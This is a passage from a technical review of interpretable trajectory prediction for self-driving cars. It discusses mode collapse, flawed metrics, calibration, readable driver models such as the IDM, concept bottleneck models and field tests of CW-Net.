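| Oracle, five joint forecasts | 86.0 | 100.0 | 18.6 |

AgentFormer is a neural network from 2021. The oracle is a comparison model that is given the cars' true paths but not their speeds, and its forecasts are meant to cover every feasible order. It still misses some, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of cars while the number of forecasts stays at five.

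In the thesis version, Hugenholtz (2024) concedes that most of the missing orders behind the 69.8 per cent figure were feasible but unlikely, so a sensible predictor might leave them out. It is more worrying that for two of the 41 pairs (4.9 per cent), none of AgentFormer's forecasts had the right order even just before it became inevitable. Two pairs are enough to show that this failure happens, but not how often, and the study didn't measure whether a planner would have caused a collision.

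A constant-velocity model, which extends each car's current motion, got the order right more often than AgentFormer's most likely forecast did. AgentFormer's forecasts included the right order in 89.3 per cent of cases, but it ranked that order first in only 74.0 per cent, so part of the error came from how it ranked its forecasts.

Named modes can still collapse into identical forecasts. The study also tested the Categorical Traffic Transformer, a 2023 model with separate named modes for the lane a car will take and for its interactions with others. With the published weights, all of its predicted modes and trajectories were identical. Hugenholtz and colleagues could not reproduce the results reported for the model and do not treat their own results as its real performance.

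### How minADE can reward meaningless modes

The usual error measures do not reliably reveal a collapse. In the running example, suppose that a car that keeps its lane is equally likely to end 4 metres ahead of or 4 metres behind its average position, depending on what the truck does. Two models may each output two forecasts:

- Model A forecasts "keep lane" at the average speed, and "cut in".
- Model B forecasts "keep lane" twice, once fast and once slow.

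If the car keeps its lane, model A's endpoint is off by 4 metres and model B's is exact. If the car cuts in, model A's endpoint is exact and model B's is off by 3.5 metres (assuming the car ends level with one of model B's two forecasts). The average minFDE is 0.73 × 4 = 2.9 metres for model A and 0.27 × 3.5 = 0.9 metres for model B. Model B never predicts the cut-in, yet its average error is about a third of model A's. The same can happen with minADE.

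The names of the modes also don't affect either measure, so swapping the labels "keep lane" and "cut in" would make a display dangerously wrong without changing the score. *Vision-based Multi-future Trajectory Prediction* (2023) points out that a model can also lower its error by spreading its forecasts widely, because only the best forecast counts.

The same conflict occurs with real models. When minADE was measured jointly for all cars in a scene, AgentFormer scored 2.86 metres and the oracle 3.56, although the oracle covered the right order every time. The comparison is slightly unfair to the oracle, which Hugenholtz designed for coverage rather than precision, but a benchmark based on minADE would still rank AgentFormer higher even though it missed more interactions.

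Knoche and colleagues show how much the choice of measure matters for a single network. Without changing the network's weights, they select six trajectories from its forecast in two ways, once to cover as many different outcomes as possible and once to get close to the true endpoint. The first selection had a miss rate of 9.0 per cent and a minFDE of 1.33 metres. The second had a higher miss rate, 12.0 per cent, but a lower minFDE, 1.03 metres. The six "modes" an engineer sees can therefore reflect the benchmark they were selected for as much as what the network predicts.

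Waymo's main measure, soft mAP, is better at detecting redundant modes. It gives credit for a confident forecast that ends within a window around the true endpoint, but none for further forecasts in the same window. It also averages over kinds of movement, such as going straight, turning left and staying still, so that common ones do not dominate. In the experiment by Knoche and colleagues, soft mAP was 0.50 for the selection made for coverage and 0.16 for the other. However, soft mAP uses only endpoints and confidence scores, so it cannot show whether a mode has the right name.

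### Are the probabilities right?

A predictor can output both modes and still mislead the planner if the probabilities are wrong. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty based on a recursive Bayesian filtering* (2026) explains that when such a model gives outcomes a probability of 80 per cent, about 80 per cent of them should occur.

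In the running example, suppose the network exaggerates its log-odds by a factor of three, outputting −3 instead of −1. The probability of a cut-in then falls from 0.27 to 0.047. The expected cost of driving on now appears to be 0.047 × 20 ≈ 0.95, slightly less than that of easing off, so the planner drives on. The most likely mode is "keep lane" in both cases, so a test that checks only the top mode would not detect the error.

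Temperature scaling, a standard fix, divides all log-odds by a constant fitted on separate data. Here the constant would be three. This works if the network is overconfident by the same factor everywhere, but it cannot restore a missing mode. Good average calibration can also hide poor calibration in the rare scenes where cars interact. According to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), calibration has received far less attention in motion prediction than uncertainty estimation in general.

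Models can do well on benchmarks without calibrated confidence scores. Soft mAP, for example, uses the scores only to sort the forecasts, so halving every score would leave the result unchanged. *ModeSeq* therefore goes too far in arguing that a model needs calibrated scores to do well on this measure. The ranking loss that *TrajFlow* adds to improve calibration has a similar limit, since forecasts in the right order can still have the wrong probabilities.

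The main measure on the Argoverse 2 benchmark, Brier-minFDE, does use the value of the probability. It adds $(1-p)^2$ to the endpoint error, where $p$ is the probability of the best forecast, and *Recover to Predict* (2026) still uses it. Reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected penalty with two modes, but not with more than two. For the artificial junction with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the best values to report are 0.61, 0.35 and 0.03. They lower the expected penalty only from 0.400 to 0.387, but do so by understating the probability of the rarest behaviour. If that behaviour were the dangerous one, a planner with the costs above would no longer ease off for it.

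Knoche and colleagues use ordinary error measures to detect poor calibration. They draw many samples from the model's own forecast and choose the six endpoints that would give the lowest minFDE if the forecast were right. Choosing endpoints this way should reduce the real error of a well-calibrated model. The error fell from 1.09 to 1.04 metres for DONUT trained to maximise the probability of complete true trajectories, but rose from 1.05 to 1.08 metres for the winner-takes-all version and from 1.34 to 2.96 metres for QCNet, another leading predictor.

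They trace QCNet's problem to the shape of its uncertainty, which is aligned with the car's last observed heading and so points the wrong way on a bend. The network compensates by widening the uncertainty in all directions. The test therefore measures the whole forecast, including the spread around each path, and does not show how far off the mode probabilities are. Measuring that requires grouping forecasts by their assigned probability and counting how often each behaviour follows.

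### Labels that do not fit what drivers do

Calibration also assumes that every real behaviour belongs to one of the modes. The driver in the running example is signalling but has no gap, and may edge towards the line and wait. Neither "keep lane" nor "cut in" describes this well. Under Deo and Trivedi's rules, a driver who starts to change lanes but gives up before crossing the line counts as keeping the lane, so the network learns that the first half of a lane change is sometimes labelled "keep lane".

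Some labels are wrong more systematically. CogDrive uses the same turning angle as the Delft study, and Huang and colleagues define a clearly negative angle as yielding and a clearly positive one as aggressive. But the sign also depends on which side the other car comes from. If our car drives north and goes first, the direction from the other car to ours turns counterclockwise when that car comes from the left and clockwise when it comes from the right. Under the literal definition, the same behaviour is labelled aggressive in one case and yielding in the other. The forecasts may still be accurate, since the network can learn what each value means in each situation, but the labels would mislead anyone who reads them.

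Carrasco Limeros and colleagues examined whether DenseTNT's modes are interpretable and admissible, meaning they stay on the road and obey traffic rules. DenseTNT's endpoints were often adjacent or almost overlapping, and about 7 per cent of its forecasts led into oncoming traffic. The researchers added a step that assigns each endpoint to nearby lanes, discards lanes whose direction differs from the car's heading by more than 45 degrees, and groups the remaining endpoints into intentions such as following the lane or changing it.

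The rule guarantees that no forecasts into oncoming traffic remain. The share of forecasts that stayed on the drivable area rose from 97 to 99 per cent. In a survey of 39 technical experts, 87.2 per cent found the grouped intentions easier to understand than the separate trajectories. This preference may come partly from the probabilities, which appeared only in the display of intentions.

Removing inadmissible forecasts makes the output tidier but can hide behaviour that the planner needs to account for. Abdel Madjid and colleagues point out that drivers speed, change lanes over solid lines and run red lights, and that a predictor has to allow for this. A car that overtakes on a country road, for example, drives towards oncoming traffic for a few seconds. It would be safer to keep such forecasts and mark them as rule-breaking.

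The intentions are also side outputs. The grouping happens after DenseTNT has selected its endpoints, so overwriting an intention would not change the forecast.

Liao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Like Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, argue against fixed categories of driver behaviour because driving is continuous and depends on context, and labelling it by hand is expensive. Their model, HiT, describes each driver with a list of continuous values, based partly on a score for aggressiveness, and still outputs probabilities for manoeuvres. It outperformed earlier models on several data sets, but these values are harder to check than a label. Other designers also use continuous values but take them from a readable driver model, so that each has a physical meaning, such as the distance a driver keeps from the car ahead.

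## Prediction models built from readable driver models and rules

Traffic engineers described driving with short equations and rules before neural networks became the usual way to predict it. Some designers build these equations into their networks, so that part of the model has a known meaning before training. Others replace the network entirely with rules.

### The Intelligent Driver Model

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) computes how hard a driver accelerates or brakes behind another vehicle. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing introduced it in 2000, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, to reproduce traffic jams they had observed on German motorways. In its usual form, the acceleration is:

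$$\dot v = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + v\,t_{gap} + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $s$ the gap to the vehicle ahead, $\Delta v$ the speed at which the car is closing in, and $s^*$ the gap the driver would like. Five parameters describe the driver:

- $v_0$, the desired speed on an empty road
- $t_{gap}$, the time gap the driver keeps to the vehicle ahead, in seconds
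- $s_0$, the distance the driver keeps at a standstill
- $a$, the maximum acceleration
- $b$, the braking that the driver finds comfortable

Suppose a car travels at 25 m/s, 60 metres behind a truck doing 20 m/s. The standard values in the Intelligent Driver Model are a desired speed of 33 m/s, a time gap of 1.6 seconds, a minimum gap of 2 metres, a maximum acceleration of 1.5 m/s² and comfortable braking of 1.67 m/s². With these values, the desired gap is 81 metres and the car brakes at 1.8 m/s². A driver with a time gap of 0.8 seconds wants a gap of only 61 metres and brakes at 0.6 m/s². Braking can exceed the comfortable rate, and if the first driver were only 40 metres behind the truck, the formula would give 5.2 m/s².

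The equation covers speed within a lane. If the driver pulls out to overtake the truck, another model has to predict it.

### A network that predicts the driver's parameters

*Learning an Interpretable Model for Driver Behavior Prediction with Inductive Biases* (Arbabi, Tavernini and colleagues, 2022) puts the IDM at the end of a neural network. The network takes three seconds of motion and outputs the IDM's five parameters, which the equation turns into accelerations for the next five seconds. Each parameter must stay between the values of a very timid and a very aggressive driver, for example between 2 and 0.5 seconds for the time gap.

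The model predicts how cars on a main road move while another car joins from a ramp. Only some drivers make room, so the network also outputs two weights that sum to 1. The model calculates one acceleration for following the car ahead and another for following the merging car, then takes their weighted average. If the two accelerations are 0.5 and −3 m/s² and the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, the car brakes at 2.3 m/s², almost entirely because of the merging car. The attention weights in ordinary predictors are harder to interpret because they multiply features without units.

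The predicted cars collided in 0.9 per cent of 2,100 simulated forecasts, against 2.4 per cent for the same network without the IDM and 6.3 to 10.5 per cent for three other networks. This test was close to the best possible case for the method because the simulated drivers also followed the IDM, so the readable layer had the same form as the process that generated the data. Arbabi and colleagues acknowledge that it remains to be seen how far the gains extend to real driving.

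Physical units let an engineer check whether a parameter is plausible, but a plausible value can still be wrong. In one example, the network estimated the desired speed, time gap and comfortable braking well, but the standstill distance and maximum acceleration poorly. The standstill distance matters only in a jam, so training hardly penalised errors in it.

Different parameters can also produce the same behaviour. In the truck example, a driver with a time gap of 0.8 seconds and a comfortable braking of 0.74 m/s² would also brake at 1.8 m/s². One driver prefers long gaps and the other prefers to brake early and gently, but they can't be told apart from a single moment. Distinguishing them requires a longer recording with varied traffic, and three seconds may not be enough.

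### Regimes as behaviour modes

Drivers also change how they drive from one moment to the next. *Markov Regime-Switching Intelligent Driver Model for Interpretable Car-Following Behavior* (Zhang, Wu and Sun, 2025) represents these changes with a model called FHMM-IDM. The model assumes that a driver is always in one of a few hidden states, or regimes, each with its own IDM parameters. A table gives the probabilities of switching between regimes. In the mixture formula for behaviour modes, the regime is the mode and the IDM gives the motion within it. A second hidden state describes the traffic, for example as dense or dissolving.

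Zhang and colleagues fitted the model to 100 pairs of cars from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. They chose the number of regimes in advance, then named each one based on its parameters. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the fitted values to a car travelling at 10 m/s, 15 metres behind another at the same speed.

| Regime | Desired speed (m/s) | Time gap (s) | Maximum acceleration (m/s²) | Acceleration in the example (m/s²) |
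|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious following | 31.5 | 1.60 | 0.13 | -0.11 |
| Aggressive following | 34.1 | 0.44 | 0.90 | +0.77 |
| Congested cruising | 11.3 | 3.09 | 0.07 | -0.50 |
| Steady-state following | 33.1 | 0.90 | 0.37 | +0.16 |
| High-speed seeking | 42.1 | 0.71 | 0.62 | +0.43 |
| Single regime for all driving | 38.6 | 0.86 | 0.14 | +0.06 |

A model with one regime predicts that the car will hardly change its speed, which is an average of very different behaviours. In a model with five regimes, overwriting the regime label changes the forecast, so the model uses the label to compute it.

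The names are less well supported. Even in the fastest of the five traffic states, the cars averaged only 10.2 m/s, or 37 km/h. At that speed the desired-speed term in the IDM is below 0.01 for either 34 or 42 m/s, so the data provide almost no evidence about which is right. "High-speed seeking" also occurred in dense traffic that averaged 3.7 m/s. Its short time gap and stronger acceleration would be a better basis for a name. The maximum acceleration for "congested cruising" is also oddly low. At 0.07 m/s², a driver would need more than two minutes to reach 10 m/s from a standstill. The fitted value probably describes how little these drivers accelerated in a queue, and a simulation that used it on an open road would make cars accelerate too slowly.

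Zhang and colleagues inferred the regime at each moment from the whole recording, including what the driver did afterwards, but a car on the road would have data only up to that moment. They compared FHMM-IDM with a single-regime IDM in four example recordings and gave no forecast errors, so the model describes driving well but has not yet been tested as a predictor. It also leaves out lane changes, including cut-ins.

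### Readable scores for possible goals

A discrete choice model can predict turns and lane changes. It gives each option a score, called its utility, and converts the scores into probabilities. The toy cut-in model is a discrete choice model with two options, where $f$ is the utility of cutting in minus the utility of keeping the lane.

Ghoul, Yahiaoui and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Goal-Based model for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Interactive Scenarios*, score 15 possible endpoints around a car:

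$$s_k = \beta_{dir}\,dir_k + \beta_{occ}\,occ_k + \beta_{col}\,col_k + z_k, \qquad P_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The first three terms measure how far endpoint $k$ lies from the current direction, how crowded the area is, and whether a neighbour is heading for a collision there. The last term, $z_k$, comes from a neural network and has no readable meaning. Another part of the network then generates paths to the best endpoints.

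Ghoul and colleagues tested the model on INTERACTION, a set of recordings from junctions, roundabouts and motorway merges, forecasting three seconds ahead. The minADE was 0.19 metres with all four terms, 0.21 with the network's score alone and 0.20 with the readable terms alone. They conclude that the readable terms alone do worse. The difference is clear in their other three variants, but in this one adding the network's score reduced the error by only one centimetre.

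Surprisingly, the coefficient for crowding is positive, as if drivers preferred crowded areas. Ghoul and colleagues suggest that many cars were heading for the same place. An engineer can at least see this problem, which would be invisible in an ordinary network.

Adding $z_k$ also shrank the coefficient for direction from −6.7 to −2.3, which suggests that the network now accounts for part of the effect this coefficient had captured. In the toy model with a truck and a gap, a hidden term of −2 would lower the probability of a cut-in from 0.88 to 0.50 while the readable terms stayed the same. An explanation based on such a model should therefore show the size of $z_k$ next to the named terms.

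### Decision trees that a computer can check

*GRIT* (Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2021) predicts a car's goal, such as a particular exit from a junction, using decision trees instead of a neural network. There is one tree for each goal and type of manoeuvre, and the trees test features like "in the correct lane", speed, and the angle of the car in its lane. Each tree starts with a likelihood of 0.5 and multiplies it by the weight of each branch taken. At one T-junction, a car in the lane for going straight on (weight 1.97) that points slightly to the left (weight 0.30) gets a likelihood of 0.29 for going straight on. *GRIT* then uses Bayes' rule to combine the likelihoods with how common each goal is.

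GRIT was tested on recordings from three German junctions and a roundabout. An LSTM was the most accurate overall. GRIT was about as accurate at two sites and slightly less accurate at the other two, perhaps because its features leave out information in the raw tracks.

Engineers can prove statements about GRIT. Brewitt and colleagues translated its trees into logic and used a solver to search for exceptions to rules. At the T-junction, the solver proved that GRIT always ranks "left" as the most probable goal for a car in the left-turn lane. The equivalent rule for going straight on failed. The solver's counterexample was a car in the correct lane, angled about 2 degrees to the left, with a speed of zero and a deceleration of 1 m/s². The tree gave it a probability of only 0.20 for going straight on.

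Brewitt and colleagues find this forecast reasonable, since the car might be about to turn. But a car can be decelerating at zero speed only for an instant, so some of the situations the solver finds may hardly ever occur. A successful proof is more valuable because it covers every combination of features, including rare ones that a test drive would miss. The proof still assumes that the features are correct, so if the map puts the car in the wrong lane, the tree will consistently make the wrong prediction.

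The method is also limited to the four sites where its 47 trees were trained, and people marked the goals at each site by hand.

### Motion equations inside a network

Neumeier, Tollkühn and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Autoencoder-Based Vehicle Trajectory Prediction with an Interpretable Latent Space*, keep the network but replace its final part, the decoder, with two equations for motorway driving:

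$$x(t) = v_x t + \tfrac{1}{2} a_x t^2, \qquad y(t) = \lambda\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu(t-2.5)}} - \frac{1}{1+e^{2.5\mu}}\right]$$

The network outputs the forward acceleration $a_x$, the size of the sideways movement $\lambda$, and its abruptness $\mu$. With $\lambda = 3.5$ and $\mu = 2$, for example, the car moves 3.45 metres (about one lane) to the left in five seconds.

On highD, an ordinary variational autoencoder was slightly more accurate, though it had seven times as many learned parameters. For both models, 95 per cent of the sideways errors were below about 2.85 metres, which is still most of a lane's width. A simple rule for classifying the manoeuvre from $\lambda$ and $\mu$ was right in 76 per cent of cases, but it labelled 28 per cent of the changes to the left as "keep lane". Neumeier and colleagues did not compare forward errors because they consider forward motion easier to predict.

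The equations limit what the network can express. The sideways movement always reaches its midpoint after 2.5 seconds, so the model cannot correctly represent a lane change that starts after four seconds. To approximate one, the network has to distort $\lambda$ and $\mu$, which then no longer mean what their names suggest. The proposed safety check treats a $\lambda$ of 8 or more as unrealistic, but with $\lambda = 8$ and $\mu = 0.4$ the car moves 3.7 metres, which is an ordinary if slow lane change. Checking the path itself would be better.

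In *TPK*, Baden, Abouelazm and colleagues (2025) use more general equations. Their network, based on a leading predictor called HPTR, outputs accelerations and turning rates within physical limits, and a motion model converts them into a trajectory. In tests on Argoverse 2, which has 250,000 city scenes, 88 per cent of HPTR's predicted trajectories contained at least one physically impossible step, compared with none of TPK's.

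After equal training, the error (minADE) rose from 0.82 to 0.97 metres. Most of the increase comes from cyclists, whose error rose from 1.07 to 1.42 metres, while the error for vehicles rose from 0.96 to 1.03 and for pedestrians from 0.44 to 0.47. Cyclists make up only 2 per cent of the road users to be predicted, but the overall figure weights the three classes equally.

Part of the loss in accuracy may come from measurement errors in the data. The same physical limits also rule out 27 per cent of the recorded trajectories, and one vehicle apparently accelerated at 202 m/s², about 20 times the acceleration of gravity. A network that obeys physics cannot reproduce such errors, so it scores worse.

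### Attention that follows a rule

TPK also guides the network's attention to other road users. A rule gives a neighbour a high score if it is inside the predicted road user's "personal space", an egg-shaped zone that stretches forwards, or if the two are getting closer. Training then moves the attention weights towards these scores. On its own, this change left the minADE at 0.82 metres.

In one scene, HPTR gave a high weight to a car far behind and a low weight to the car directly ahead, and the guided network corrected this. But the guided weights look plausible because training rewarded them for matching a sensible rule, which does not make them faithful to how the network produces its forecast. The rule does not constrain the earlier layers, which have already mixed information from the neighbours into the features, so a car with a low weight in the last layer can still affect the forecast.

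Baden and colleagues suggest that a large gap between the network's attention and the rule could be used to flag a bad forecast. The correlation between this gap and the error was 0.13 in a network trained without the rule, 0.23 in the best guided version and 0.12 in the final model. In the final model, the gap therefore accounts for only about 1.4 per cent of the variation in the error, far too little for a warning system.

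### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that decisions with serious consequences should use interpretable models instead of black boxes with post hoc explanations. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it, so in practice explanations are sometimes wrong. Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. In one example, three rules based on age, sex and past offences predict re-arrest in a Florida county about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score with more than 130 factors. In work on New York's power grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent. Correcting the data improved performance more, and readable results made those corrections easier.

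Her claim is strongest for data that already consist of meaningful features. For images, she claims only that some forms of interpretability need not reduce accuracy. Traffic prediction is between the two, because coordinates become meaningful only once someone turns them into features such as "in the correct lane".

| Readable part | Test data | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM as last layer | Simulated merging | Same network without IDM | Fewer collisions (0.9 against 2.4 per cent) |
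| Utilities plus network term | Junctions, roundabouts, merges | Same network without utilities | minADE 0.19 against 0.21 m |
| Decision trees | Four fixed sites | LSTM | Similar at two, slightly worse at two |
| Motorway equations | Motorway | Ordinary autoencoder | Slightly worse |
| Attention rule | City traffic | Retrained HPTR | No change (0.82 m) |
| Attention rule and physical limits | City traffic | Retrained HPTR | minADE 0.97 against 0.82 m |

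The results in which readable models matched their baselines support Rudin's narrow claim that a loss of accuracy is not inevitable. They are weak evidence that a readable predictor can match the best networks, since most of the baselines were modest and the first test was a simulation that suited the method. Readable models had larger errors than stronger models did. The choice model's minADE was 0.19 metres, nearly twice the 0.10 of SAN, which also uses a map. TPK reached 0.90 metres with longer training, compared with 0.69 for the official HPTR, which trained even longer and with a different loss function. These gaps are upper limits on the accuracy lost to readability, because the models differ in other ways too.

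*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates Rudin's proposal as a requirement that anyone deploying a black box for a high-stakes decision first prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. Taken literally, this requirement would be impossible to meet, because failing to find such a model does not prove that none exists. Rudin's weaker proposal, that companies must report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, would be workable for driving. Companies would need to report accuracy on rare interactions separately, because an average hides the errors on them.

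### What the network still hides

Decision trees and FHMM-IDM contain no neural network, so an engineer can trace every step. Much of the computation in the hybrid models remains unreadable. Neumeier and colleagues' model computes its forecast from three readable numbers, but a network with 30,020 learned parameters produces those numbers. If $\lambda$ is 3.5, the engineer knows that the model forecasts a lane change, but not why the network produced that value.

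The readable numbers make this easier to investigate. An engineer can compare a predicted time gap with the one the driver has kept so far, or apply an attribution method to that single number instead of to a whole path. Both checks are more informative if the network can affect the forecast only through the readable numbers. With the IDM layer, all information about the driver must pass through the five parameters and two weights, much as a concept bottleneck forces it through named concepts. In Ghoul and colleagues' model, the part that generates the path also receives the network's own summary of the scene, so the path can change even when the chosen goal and all the readable utilities stay the same.

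## Making the decision pass through named concepts

A concept bottleneck is a layer of named concepts through which all information for the final result must pass. Unlike the parameters of the IDM layer, the concepts can be anything people can label, such as "slow truck ahead".

### From input to concepts to output

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its name and a general form. One network, $g$, turns the input $x$ into concept values, and a second, $f$, computes the output from those values alone:

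$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c)$$

The toy cut-in model could serve as $f$. The first network, $g$, would then estimate T, G and S from the recorded tracks. Suppose there is a truck and a gap, but $g$ misses the gap, so the forecast is a 12 per cent chance of cutting in. An engineer who sees the gap in the recording changes G from 0 to 1, and the forecast rises to 88 per cent without retraining.

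Training requires examples with concept labels as well as correct outputs. Koh and colleagues compare three ways to do it:

- **Independent:** $g$ learns to predict the concept labels, and $f$ learns separately from the true labels.
- **Sequential:** $g$ learns first, then $f$ learns from $g$'s predictions, mistakes included.
- **Joint:** both learn at once, by minimising a weighted sum of the errors in the output and in the concepts:

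$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

If $\lambda$ is small, training rewards a good final output even when the concept values drift away from their labels.

On knee x-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists use, the joint model had an error of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, it was wrong in 19.9 per cent of cases, compared with 17.5 per cent for an ordinary network. Replacing two of the ten predicted x-ray concepts with the radiologists' values reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model with a very small $\lambda$, substituting correct concept values made the output slightly worse, because $f$ had learned to use the concept units in a way that did not match their named concepts.

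Nobody in a moving car has time to correct concepts, so in driving, correcting them is mainly useful to engineers reviewing a recording. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two user studies in which, even without time pressure, about a third of the participants who could correct concepts never did.

### Outputs that the decision can ignore

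Many driving networks compute readable outputs next to the path instead of before it. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes models that also output the outlines of objects, their distance and their movement in the image. The training loss for one such planner is:

$$L = L_{perception} + \beta\, L_{planning}$$

This rewards good perception and good planning but does not require the plan to depend on the perception output, which may therefore be only a side output.

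Side outputs are still useful because they can improve training. In the bird experiment by Koh and colleagues, a network that predicted the concepts as a side output was wrong in 16.2 per cent of cases, fewer than either the bottleneck or the ordinary network. This lower error rate does not show whether the concepts explain the network's answer.

*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) shows that a model's plan can depend very little on the detections it displays. The study fed blank images to VAD, an end-to-end model that also receives the car's own speed and acceleration. Perception broke down completely, yet the planned paths hardly changed. Even with normal images, then, VAD's detections could be right while its plan depended mostly on the car's current motion. The test was open-loop, where carrying on as before is usually close to what the human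 driver did, so it may overstate the problem for driving in traffic. *MAP* (2025) similarly argues that earlier designs either underused the maps they drew or never tested the maps' role in planning.

A third arrangement gives $f$ both the concepts and a direct connection to the input. Overwriting a concept can then change the output, but the result is hard to interpret. If the second part of the toy model also received the tracks, an engineer could set the gap to 0 and still get a high forecast, because $f$ could compute the gap from them.

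### Paths scored on a readable cost map

Some planners made the decision pass through something readable before concept bottlenecks had a name. The planner by Zeng and colleagues, presented in *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (2021), computes a cost for every position at every moment of the next few seconds. It then adds up the costs along many candidate paths and picks the cheapest. *Lift, Splat, Shoot* (2020) does this from camera images with 1,000 template paths. If $c(x,y)$ is the cost at a position, the probability of path $\tau_i$ is:

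$$p(\tau_i) = \frac{\exp\big(-\sum_{(x,y)\in\tau_i} c(x,y)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(-\sum_{(x,y)\in\tau_j} c(x,y)\big)}$$

A path with a total cost of 1 is thus $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as one with a total cost of 3. An engineer can raise the cost at one spot and calculate exactly how the choice changes, which is impossible with a side output.

However, the costs are not tied to named concepts, so a high cost in our lane could stand for a car, a kerb or a quirk of the recordings. The costs also do not depend on the objects that Zeng and colleagues' planner displays, so the planner could show a pedestrian at a spot with a low cost.

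Sadat, Casas and colleagues (2020), in *Perceive, Predict, and Plan*, closed this gap by using the forecast itself to score paths. Their network predicts a map of the positions each class of road user will occupy, and the planner penalizes paths that enter those positions. Erasing a pedestrian from the map therefore also removes the penalty for that pedestrian. In closed-loop simulation, the planner produced much safer paths than earlier planners. But the map only shows where things are, so it cannot represent a judgement about the whole situation, such as "approaching a stopped vehicle".

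### How CW-Net changes a planner

The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) adds judgements of this kind to an existing planner. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, *Nature*, September 2026) reports a test of CW-Net on a real car. The study comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the robotaxi company Motional.

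The original planner works in four steps:

1. A generator proposes 146 candidate trajectories. Fixed rules supply 143 of them and a prediction network the other three.
2. An encoder summarises the scene, which the perception software describes as a list of objects.
3. A second encoder combines this summary with each candidate $i$ into a list of numbers, $z_i$.
4. A reward layer $R$ turns $z_i$ into a score for how human-like the candidate is, and the car follows the candidate with the highest score.

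The planner learned its scores from 80 hours of expert driving through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what drivers value from what they do.

CW-Net replaces only the last step. A concept classifier $C$ turns $z_i$ into concept values, and a new reward layer $R'$ computes the score from those values alone:

$$c_i = C(z_i), \qquad r'_i = R'(c_i)$$

The researchers froze the generator and both encoders, then trained $C$ and $R'$ together on the average of two losses. One loss compares the concept values with scenario-type labels, and the other compares the chosen trajectory with the original planner's choice. CW-Net therefore learns to copy the planner, including its mistakes, which is what an engineer looking for them would want.

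One version used eight concepts, including "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to another vehicle" (within 3 metres), and was trained on 500,000 scenarios. Another used ten concepts, including "close to cyclist", and was trained on 3 million scenarios.

### How well it drives and how well it names

On nuPlan, a benchmark that simulates driving in closed loop, CW-Net and the original planner differed by less than 1 per cent on every measure, which shows that CW-Net is a good copy. The planner itself performed unevenly. When starting from a stop, it avoided collisions in only 81 per cent of cases and covered 74 per cent of the distance a human driver did. Tomov (2026), of Motional, describes it in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* as an earlier experimental version with notable gaps.

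The concepts were much less accurate. On scenarios held out from training, the averages were:

| Measure | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54% | Share of all answers that were right |
| Precision | 23% | Share of reported concepts that were really present |
| Recall | 77% | Share of concepts present that the classifier reported |
| F1 score | 0.31 | Combines precision and recall; 1 is perfect |

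A single concept with these values would be present in about 16 per cent of scenarios, but the classifier would report it in 55 per cent. A classifier that always output "absent" would be right 84 per cent of the time. The averages also cover large differences between concepts, with an F1 score of 0.82 for "slow" and near zero for "close to cyclist". A precision of 23 per cent is hard to reconcile with the claim in MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* that the large training set lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings.

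Kenny and colleagues argue that the concepts a model predicts inaccurately are often the most useful ones. If the frozen encoders do not distinguish red lights from green, a classifier on top of them cannot either, and its failure is evidence of a gap in the planner. This is a reasonable way to find gaps, but a low score can also come from poor labels, or from the second loss shifting the concept values towards whatever helps choose a trajectory.

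### Three surprises on a test track

The researchers put CW-Net on a Motional car on a private track, with a safety driver, a support engineer and a researcher on board. A dashboard displayed the concept values as percentages. They planned only the outline of each day and recorded what the driver thought before and after looking at the explanation.

The car kept stopping shortly before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver blamed the zone, but the display showed a high value for "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from parked vehicles nearby, the value fell and the car drove on. The researchers later put the threshold for this concept at 0.94, so a driver who saw 90 per cent might wrongly expect the car to stop.

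According to the methods section, this case ran on a different version, in which the concept classifier worked in parallel with the original reward layer. The concept was therefore a side output and could not have caused the stop. Although the prediction came true, the case is not evidence for the bottleneck.

At another place, the car always stopped beside a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked just before each stop, although the road ahead was clear. When the team removed the cone, the car stopped at the same spot again, with almost the same speeds and concept values, which rules out the cone as the cause. The team changed only the scene. Setting the concept to zero and seeing whether the car drives on would test the explanation more directly.

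The car reliably stopped for a cyclist, yet the concept "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent. The driver noticed the low figure and began to switch on self-driving at lower speeds. The researchers then found that the perception software had detected the cyclist, but nobody had configured the planner to receive cyclists as input. The planner had chosen trajectories that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate emergency system had braked.

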